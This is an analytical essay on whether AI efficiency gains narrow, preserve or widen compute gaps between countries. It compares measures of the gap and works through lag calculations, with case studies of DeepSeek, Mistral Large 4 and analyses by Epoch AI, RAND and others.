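# Whether Efficiency Gains Narrow or Reverse Compute Gaps Between Countries

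## Compute gaps, efficiency gains and how to measure their effect

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Countries hold very unequal amounts of it, and the gap between the United States and China is the best documented. Developers keep getting more from a given budget because researchers find methods that reach the same model performance with fewer calculations, and engineers build chips that perform more calculations per dollar. Both improvements help countries with many chips as well as those with few, and analysts disagree about whether they narrow the gap, leave it unchanged, widen it or could even reverse it. They disagree partly because people use the word "gap" for at least three different quantities.

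### What compute is for, and why countries differ in it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts hardware, software and infrastructure together as compute. The usual unit for a single training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the largest runs take well over 10²⁵ of them. Analysts tend to measure a country's whole stock of chips in H100-equivalents, counting each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

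Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training runs produce the finished model. Experiments come earlier and test new designs or data mixes, mostly at smaller scale. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the three and warns that an analysis built around inference leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments.

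Serving customers, capability research and safety research also compete for compute. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), their shares sum to one, so more compute for one use leaves less for the others. National totals can therefore be misleading. Suppose a leader owns 16 times as much compute as a follower but devotes a quarter of it to developing new models, while the follower devotes half. The leader then has only 8 times as much compute for model development.

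Chip supply explains much of the compute gap between countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and a handful of firms make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds each chip data fast enough to keep it in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this supply chain as narrow enough to monitor. Governments can also restrict a supply chain this narrow, and since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit Chinese purchases of advanced chips. Capital and electricity also limit how much compute a country has. A large data centre costs billions of dollars and can draw hundreds of megawatts, so a country that is free to buy chips may still lack the money to buy them in bulk or the grid capacity to run them.

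### From dollars to performance

Algorithmic efficiency is the model performance achieved with a given number of operations. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Energy efficiency is the number of operations performed per unit of electricity. It matters most where power is scarcer than money, because a more efficient chip lets the same grid connection support more computing. It also affects price-performance, since power and cooling are part of the cost of running a chip.

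Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, join the first two in a short chain. Let i be the investment in dollars, b the number of operations it pays for, and p the performance of the resulting model. Hardware price-performance is the function f_h that turns dollars into operations, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency is the function f_a that turns operations into performance, so p = f_a(b). Put together:

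p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, so a fixed level of performance requires less investment each year (the access effect), and a fixed investment buys more performance (the performance effect).

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, according to figures cited by Pilz et al. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) isolated the algorithmic part of such declines by counting operations instead of dollars. They found that the operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have gained 11-fold over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains give a nearly 500-fold improvement.

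DeepSeek-V3 is more relevant to national gaps, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained it under export controls. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong results with that amount of chip time to algorithmic improvements, which correspond to a better f_a.

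Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a reference year. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year, the run counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, because the older methods would have needed that much to reach the same result.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out a weakness in the concept of effective compute. Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can cut the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, but it brings no comparable reduction for levels that no model has reached. A follower that distils may appear to have multiplied its effective compute, but the multiplier no longer applies at the frontier.

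### How fast algorithms improve

For several years the standard estimate of efficiency gains was about 3x a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on the same text-prediction datasets. It fitted an equation linking prediction error to model size and the amount of training data, with each unit of both counting for more each year. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later fine-tuning that has since become a large part of model development. Even for pre-training the estimate is uncertain, and with updated data Epoch AI gives the interval as 1.5x to 64x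 a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took another route. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that the score C depends on training compute F as

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from scaling up compute, and b captures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

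The whole result depends on k, though, and k is based on twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone would give a rate of 4x and the Llama 3.1 family alone 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Tracking the models with the best algorithms for their size, instead of the most capable models, raised the central estimate to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest of the prominent estimates. For each capability level, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level and fits a line through them. The median across capability levels is a 16x fall in required compute per year, and a weighted average gives about 60x.

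Estimates for individual levels range from about 2x to about 30,000x, which critics who replied to the full post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. They suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Removing both lowered the average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x, so these models matter less than the critics thought. The critics also objected that newer models may just be better trained for the benchmarks, which is harder to test. Taking earlier work into account, the researcher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

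Part of the difference between 3x and 60x comes from the distinction between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls once some model has reached it. Anyone can measure it from release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that better algorithms would bring at a given amount of compute. Measuring it involves estimating a counterfactual, such as what a developer in 2012 could have built with today's computing budgets.

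There are good reasons to expect faster catch-up. Followers can distil the leader's model or use it to generate training data. They also know that the target is reachable, and often know roughly how to reach it. The first model to reach a capability level may also have used more compute than it needed. In the MIRI data, Grok 3 was the first to pass one capability threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with about an order of magnitude less estimated compute, a gap too large to be explained by efficiency gains made in that week.

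Estimates for inference are lower. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a figure of about 2.5x a year, with a range of roughly 1.5x to 7.5x. He gives most weight to an estimate of how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score has declined. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a more general problem. Compute and software grew together, so gains credited to better algorithms may come from more compute. Some methods also save much more at large scale than at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a total gain of only 7.9x for very small models, compared with the 22,000x over ten years that the older trend implies.

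Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10x a year for efficiency gains, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and notes that the guess might change from day to day. The evidence reasonably supports gains of several-fold a year, but no single estimate is very reliable, so any argument about national compute gaps that depends on one is weak.

### Three measures of a gap

The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Compute can mean installed chips, the largest training run or spending, and R can differ depending on which is used.

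The capability lag is the number of months a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. Analysts can calculate it by dividing the difference in benchmark scores by the yearly gain at the frontier. In late 2025, for example, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 points a year, which is a spread of four or five months.

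A third measure is whether a country can reach a fixed level of capability at all, regardless of who reached it first. This may be the only measure that matters to a government worried about a particular capability, such as help with designing a weapon. It behaves differently from the other two because the level stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) extends this reasoning to the point where a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

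The lag and the ratio are connected, and in the simplest case the connection takes two lines of algebra. Assume that both countries have the same algorithms at the same time, that their compute grows at the same pace, and that capability depends only on effective compute. If the leader has effective compute E today, the follower has E/R. Let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After L years the follower has g^L × E/R, and it draws level with the leader's present position when this equals E. So g^L = R, and therefore

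L = ln R / ln g

This example assumes that the leader has 16 times the follower's compute (R = 16), which is a round number and not an estimate of the American lead over China. It also assumes that compute grows 4x a year, the rate used in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and slightly below the 5x that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest training runs. If algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year and the lag is ln 16 / ln 12 = 1.12 years, or about 13 months. If algorithms improve 9x a year, effective compute grows 36x a year and the lag drops to about 9 months, although the leader still has 16 times the compute.

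| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag in months | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (no progress) | 4x | 24 | 16 |
| 3x | 12x | 13 | 16 |
| 6x | 24x | 10–11 | 16 |
| 9x | 36x | 9 | 16 |
| 16x | 64x | 8 | 16 |
| 60x | 240x | 6 | 16 |

When two countries benefit equally from efficiency gains, the lag between them shortens but the ratio of their compute stays the same. Someone who measures the lag and reports that the gap is closing can therefore be right, as can someone who measures the ratio and reports that it has not changed.

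Because the lag depends on logarithms, going from no algorithmic progress to 3x a year shortens it by almost eleven months, while going from 16x to 60x shortens it by only two. Much of the disagreement about the true rate therefore matters less for the lag than the spread of estimates would suggest. At 12x growth, halving R shortens the lag by a little over three months, whether R falls from 16 to 8 or from 8 to 4.

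Where catch-up progress is faster than frontier progress, the formula should use the catch-up rate. The follower is waiting for the compute needed to reach an old capability level to fall to the amount it has, and the leader's pace doesn't affect that wait. On this reading, if the MIRI figures are right, the lower rows of the table apply, with lags of six to eight months.

The three measures can diverge when the two countries' compute grows at different rates. Suppose export controls freeze the follower's compute while the leader's continues to grow 4x a year, and both still share algorithms that improve 3x a year. The follower must then make up a 16-fold shortfall through algorithms alone, which takes ln 16 / ln 3, or about two and a half years, instead of the 13 months it would have taken with growing compute. By then the ratio has risen from 16 to about 530, and the lag grows with each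 later level. Yet the follower has reached the level that the leader held at the start. If the controls were meant to keep that level out of reach, they delayed the follower by about 17 months.

All of these figures rest on the strong assumption that countries share the same algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach a given capability. An efficiency difference multiplies R in the formula. If a follower's methods need twice the leader's compute, the effective ratio rises from 16 to 32, and the lag is nearly 17 months at 12x growth. If they need half the compute, the effective ratio falls to 8 and the lag is 10 months.

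## The view that efficiency gains narrow the gap

A country with less compute can reach a fixed level of capability more easily each year, because the compute required keeps falling. Few people in this debate dispute this. Those who expect the gap itself to narrow also claim that the leader gains less and less from extra compute, and that a shortage of chips pushes the follower to find savings that a well-supplied developer has little reason to look for.

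### A fixed capability gets cheaper

The cost of training the ImageNet classifier fell by a factor of nearly four each year between 2017 and 2021. The cost of training language models has fallen at a similar rate. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train. Pilz and colleagues note that Mosaic claimed to match it two years later for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about 3.2x a year, although the claim comes from a company that sold training services.

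If efficiency improves 3.2x a year, a country that can afford a hundredth of what the pioneer spent reaches the same level after four years, and one that can afford a thousandth needs six. Each further tenfold drop in budget adds only two years, so even very large differences in wealth delay a country by a few years. For some tasks the delay eventually makes almost no difference, because performance has a ceiling. Handwritten digit classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a country that builds one today gets practically the same product as the leader.

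A recent example from outside the United States and China is Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters that the French company Mistral released in preview on 6 October 2026. Anyone will be able to download it from 27 October, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* rounds the number to 4,000 and puts the power draw at about 10 megawatts. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, told Journal du Net that most Chinese labs use two to three times as many chips, and that the largest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million.

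If "several hundred thousand" means 300,000, the largest competitors have roughly 80 to 260 times Mistral's chips. With equally good algorithms and effective compute growing 12x a year, the formula L = ln R / ln g gives a lag of 21 to 27 months. Lample's comparison probably overstates the ratio, because he compares one training cluster with chips that the largest companies may also use to serve customers. A developer with about one per cent of the leaders' chips should expect to be around two years behind them, not shut out.

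Independent tests put Mistral's Large 4 close behind several Chinese models. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave it 38 points on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index, the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists five Chinese models above it, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 39 to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46. Xiaomi's model is about the same size as Mistral's and costs $0.13 per index task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at list price.

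The gap between Large 4 and the American models depends on the task. Large 4 trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software development test, but Journal du Net reports that it tripled Astra's score on a benchmark of legal work. On Artificial Analysis's combined cybersecurity index, Large 4 scored 50, six points below Grok 4.7. It had the highest score on one component, at 82%, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%. Those two models had declined some of the tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of what they can do.

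Mistral trained Large 3, the predecessor from December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, so the number of chips rose by only about a quarter between the two models. Faster chips, better methods and possibly a longer training run must account for most of the improvement, but the chip count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Mistral's staff still describe compute as their main limit. Pierre Stock, the vice president of science, told Journal du Net that the ability to scale up makes the difference in training, and that this depends on computing power. Lample said that a lack of compute had made frequent releases difficult, and that chips bought with money from an earlier funding round would arrive only in the following weeks. Mistral aims for a gigawatt of capacity to share between customers and research, about 100 times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4.

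Countries without their own training cluster also gain access to the model once Mistral publishes it. Compressed versions will run on four to eight Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. A government or a large hospital could buy that many and run a model roughly level with some Chinese open-weight models, although serving a whole population would take far more hardware.

### Diminishing returns to compute

The access effect alone doesn't bring the follower closer to a leader who keeps advancing. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, makes the stronger claim that the difference in performance between rich and poor developers eventually shrinks, even if the rich ones raise their budgets every year and the poor ones never do.

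*AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes the paper's model. A leading developer and a "meek" one both start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader multiplies its budget by 3.6 each year, while the meek developer's budget stays the same. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. The researchers assume that chips double in power about every two years and that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute about every eight months.

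They measure performance by loss, a penalty for assigning a low probability to the text that comes next. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is reducible loss, which falls as a power of compute in the scaling laws they use. Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so each removes less in absolute terms than the one before.

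In a simplified version of the model, reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration. Shared progress in chips and algorithms multiplies the meek developer's effective compute by about 4 a year. The leader gets the same gain and also increases its budget, so its effective compute grows 14.4x a year. If both start with a reducible loss of 1, then after t years the meek developer's is 4^(−0.05t) and the leader's is 14.4^(−0.05t).

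| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | $605,000 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 10 | $366 million | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 20 | $134 trillion | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson report that the difference in loss grows for about ten years and then shrinks. The leader pulls ahead while there is plenty of loss left to remove. Later it has removed most of what it can, while the meek developer keeps improving. The timing depends heavily on the exponent, and at −0.15 the difference would peak after little more than three years. The researchers think the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived.

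The budget in the last row of the table, $134 trillion, is more than the whole world produces in a year, so the assumed spending growth of 3.6x a year has to end long before that point. Once the leader's budget grows no faster than the follower's, the difference in loss shrinks, whatever the exponent.

Two countries whose compute grows at the same pace are already in that position. If the leader again has 16 times the follower's compute, the follower's reducible loss is always about 15% higher, since 16^0.05 is about 1.15. If the leader's reducible loss is 1.00 today, the follower's is 1.15. After both increase their effective compute 1,000-fold, which takes a little under three years at 12x a year, their losses are 0.71 and 0.81. The absolute difference falls from 0.149 to 0.105, or by about 29%.

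Nothing else about the gap has changed, however. The leader still has 16 times the compute, the follower still has 15% more reducible loss, and the lag is still 13 months. The argument from diminishing returns therefore holds only if the absolute difference in loss is what matters.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that as the difference in loss between two models shrinks, an observer needs to see more text to tell them apart, so users would find it increasingly hard to notice that they had the cheaper model. They also expect diminishing returns when developers use more compute to run a model, at least under current conditions. Data on commercially available models with fixed inference budgets show capabilities converging quickly, though the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls these data suggestive and still sparse.

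On the benchmark MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from international law to religion, the model predicts little difference between rich and poor developers at first, then a large one, then convergence. The final convergence is weak evidence of equal ability, because no AI system can score above the maximum, and two systems that both reach it may still differ a great deal on a harder exam.

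Critics can reply that a small difference in loss may come with a large difference in what models can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as loss on a test set, from capabilities, such as the ability to solve programming problems. Performance rises continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A follower's model with slightly higher loss could therefore lack an ability that the leader's model has.

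This can happen with long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the task in about 90% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 37%. An observer who watched only a few steps would hardly notice the difference between the models, because it is less than one percentage point per step.

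Progress narrows this gap for a task of fixed length. If both models cut their error rates tenfold, the leader completes the 100-step task in 99% of attempts and the follower in 90%. On a task of 1,000 steps, the results are again 90% and 37%. Whether the follower catches up depends on whether useful tasks stay the same length or grow as models improve. The length hardly changes for translating documents or sorting medical images, but in research and software development there are always longer projects to take on.

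The argument is also weaker when countries compete directly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that in competitive games a player whose compute grows exponentially might keep pulling away, because a small advantage can decide who wins. Returns may diminish there too once both sides come close to perfect play, but few real conflicts have a known perfect strategy. The researchers are also unsure whether their model holds when developers train on synthetic or specially selected data, which could teach a model to do more than imitate people. These exceptions cover much of what governments fear from a rival. The argument is most convincing for ordinary commercial and public uses, where a good model is enough even if it isn't the best.

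### Scarcity as a spur to invention

Shared progress can narrow the gap only in these limited ways, but a follower that improves its algorithms faster than the leader would narrow it in every sense. DeepSeek is usually cited as evidence that a shortage of chips can cause this. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained V3, a model at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a version trained to reason through problems before answering, and charged so little for it that technology stocks plunged. Some commentators concluded that American export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient.

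The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. The comparison is roughly fair because the H800 calculates as fast as the H100 that Meta used, though it exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

Most of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, or word fragment. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.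 By this estimate, Llama took about 11.5 times as much compute as V3, nearly the same as the ratio of chip-hours.

The sparse design can therefore account for almost all of the difference between the two runs, and each chip did about the same amount of useful work per hour. DeepSeek's other techniques seem to have made up for the H800's slower links between chips and the heavy extra traffic from moving text between the experts. Its engineers scheduled the calculations so that chips kept working while data travelled between them. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory per number and can double a chip's peak speed.

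Another technique mainly makes the model cheaper to run. A language model has to keep a record of the text it has already processed, and this record takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. DeepSeek compresses the record, and reported that it was 93% smaller in V2, the model before V3, than in one of the company's earlier models. A smaller record lets one chip serve more users at once.

R1 started from V3 and added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Developers often use a second large model to estimate how good each attempt is. DeepSeek instead sampled several answers to the same question and compared their scores, which saved the compute and memory a second model would have needed. The company later put the cost of this additional training at $294,000. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that R1 cost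 4% as much to use as o1, the comparable OpenAI model. It also warns that DeepSeek's profit margins might have been thin, so the price may exaggerate the technical advantage.

The $5.6 million covers less than the headlines suggested. It is what renting chips for the final training run would have cost, at $2 for each of 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. RAND compares training a model to a chemical experiment in which a company tries many mixtures before it finds the right formula, and failed training runs use compute too. DeepSeek also operated a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that it had acquired before the controls. A country that tried to reproduce V3 with $5.6 million and no such cluster would probably fail.

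V3 looks less exceptional against the longer trend than beside Llama. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly six times as much as V3. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and if the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it should fall about sixfold over that period. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on many tests, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B makes the achievement look larger because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token.

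RAND draws the same conclusion about the trend and rejects the claim that export controls made DeepSeek efficient. American companies also work to get more out of fixed budgets, as their smaller and cheaper models show. They can apply DeepSeek's methods to hundreds of thousands of chips, and may already have found similar methods and kept them private. Scarcity may encourage efficiency, but it also limits the experiments researchers use to find more efficient methods. RAND argues that if less compute led to better innovation, small startups would lead the field instead of companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips.

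The comparison with startups is weaker evidence than RAND suggests. The claim about scarcity concerns how much performance a developer gets from each unit of compute, and a startup could be the most efficient developer in the world without having the best model. A fair test would compare developers' efficiency and separate the effect of scarcity from the effects of talent and experience.

RAND's argument about timing is stronger. The controls had barely affected the hardware DeepSeek used. The company bought its A100 chips before the rules existed, and the United States did not ban H800 sales until October 2023. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China after that, but the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. The same number of H20s would have taken about a year, assuming that the engineers used them equally well. Liang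 Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that the embargo on high-end chips is the company's main constraint.

Scarcity very likely influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. They worked hard on the slow links between H800 chips, a problem that the export rules had created and that Meta's engineers faced to a lesser degree. We can't tell from V3 whether this produced more efficiency overall or only directed the work towards a particular obstacle, because nobody knows what the same team would have built with unrestricted chips.

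Mistral is only partly comparable to DeepSeek, because its compute is limited by money and delivery times rather than export controls. Its staff also say they became more efficient out of necessity. Stock told Journal du Net that Mistral has proprietary techniques that let it match or beat competitors with much less compute. The company credits new reinforcement learning algorithms and a system that generates hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments for the model. If that account is right, a shortage of money can push a developer to save compute just as export controls can. But Mistral has an obvious interest in making the claim, and Large 4 still scored below Chinese models whose developers, by Lample's estimate, mostly had two to three times as many chips.

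Even a large efficiency gain narrows the gap only until the leader has it too. If a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute finds methods that cut its compute needs elevenfold, as DeepSeek-V3 did relative to Llama 3.1 405B, the effective ratio drops from 16 to about 1.5. At 12x growth, the lag falls from 13 months to less than two. But DeepSeek published its methods. Once the leader adopts them and gains as much, the effective ratio returns to 16 and the lag to 13 months.

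## The view that efficiency gains leave the gap in place or widen it

When a small developer gets more from its chips, a large developer can usually make the same gain on many more chips. Pilz and colleagues base their model on this point, and published a peer-reviewed version of their paper at the AAAI conference in 2025. In the model, an access effect lets followers reach the previous best performance, and a performance effect lets the largest investors exceed it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors can stay ahead and keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

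### Who reaches new capabilities first

The paper assumes three kinds of developer. Large compute investors try to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI tools to their products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. The paper also assumes that each developer spends a constant amount, that all benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the models it trains. Any model that performs above a certain level has "Capability X".

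The paper gives no budgets, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a model with Capability X costs $1 billion to train in year 0, and efficiency improves tenfold every two years, the rate implied by Mosaic's claim about GPT-3. The table converts each developer's budget into what the performance it buys would have cost in year 0.

| Year | Large investor, spending $100 million | Secondary actor, spending $1 million | Individual, spending $10,000 |
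|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 2 | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 6 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The large investor reaches Capability X in year 2, the secondary actor in year 6 and the individual in year 10. By year 6, the large investor can train a model with 100 times the effective compute that Capability X requires. Heim and Pilz's summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, supposes that the large investor has found an even more dangerous Capability Y by then. By year 10, all three have access to Capability X, but the large investor still has 100 times the secondary actor's budget and 10,000 times the individual's.

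When a new capability appears suddenly, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to face little competition until efficiency gains let others match it. Smaller companies may have to specialise. In 2023, several models much weaker than GPT-4 on general tests beat it in niches such as finance and coding assistance.

### What could change the result

Pilz and colleagues go on to relax the assumptions of constant budgets and shared progress.

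Training budgets have been rising. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years earlier, an increase of about 2.8x a year. If the large investor in the example increases its budget at that pace, it reaches Capability X after about one year instead of two. The secondary actor still needs six years, so the lag grows from four years to five. Pilz and colleagues accept that budgets can't grow this way indefinitely, but they expect the growth to extend the leaders' advantage at least in the near future.

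Access to better methods is also unequal. Large investors can hire top researchers, who often find improvements first. These investors also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. Open-weight releases reduce this inequality, because followers can then use a capability without paying to develop it.

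Performance ceilings, such as the one for recognising handwritten digits, also help followers. Some ceilings are practical, as when a voice-control system needs to recognise only a few commands and would gain nothing from understanding rarer words. But leaders may keep their customers even after others catch up, which Pilz and colleagues call a winner-takes-all effect. Google, for example, built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder to switch to a rival.

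Zero-sum competition, in which a developer gains only by doing better than its opponent, favours the leader. A trading firm with a slightly faster system can take most of the profit from a price difference, and a lawyer needs only a better argument than the other side's to win.

Heim and Pilz write that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve. Their model gives no reason to expect efficiency gains alone to widen the gap. Any widening comes from the leaders' faster spending and private methods.

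### A method that both sides can use

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. That comparison leaves out larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so it is a poor guide to the compute gap between the United States and China.

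According to the essay, a method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both can use it equally well, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold, no matter how much compute the method saves. Followers can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only invention could put them ahead of the leaders, although catching up by other means would make it easier to overtake them later.

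Epoch AI doubts that followers will invent faster than leaders, because leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google also developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer architecture. This record is only suggestive, since Epoch AI acknowledges that these ideas may not have required much compute. A shortage of compute may also encourage followers to take risks, while a leader with much larger training runs loses more when a risky idea fails.

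Copying helps both sides, because large developers read the research that smaller ones publish, and researchers move between the two in both directions. Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile.

Distillation favours the follower, but Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation is worth a factor of three, the effective gap falls from 10x to 3.3x. With effective compute growing 12x a year, that cuts the follower's lag from 11 months to 6.

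The essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole disadvantage at the frontier, though it describes its evidence as limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. It predicts little narrowing between the United States and China over the next two to three years, because export controls remain and China can't quickly expand its chip production. The gap could widen as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. After that, the gap depends on smuggling, rented chips, Chinese manufacturing and how much the Chinese government wants to invest.

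Epoch AI also suggests that Chinese developers may prefer to offer somewhat weaker models at much lower prices rather than compete at the frontier. If so, their distance from the frontier is a poor measure of their success.

### Total compute and the number of AI workers

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the Pilz paper, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the best model. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still have the more important advantage of greater total compute. Developers use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country's total compute determines how many users its companies can serve, how many copies of a model they can run and how many projects they can pursue at once.

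Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units, pays more for each and has less room to try new products. He puts the US share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4, although he also describes the US advantage as roughly tenfold.

A follower that matches the leader's flagship model has to use a larger share of its compute to do so. Suppose training the model takes three percentage points of total compute from each country's share. The United States then has 74 points left for everything else and China has 9, so the ratio between them rises from 6.4 to 8.2. If training takes six points, the ratio rises to almost 12.

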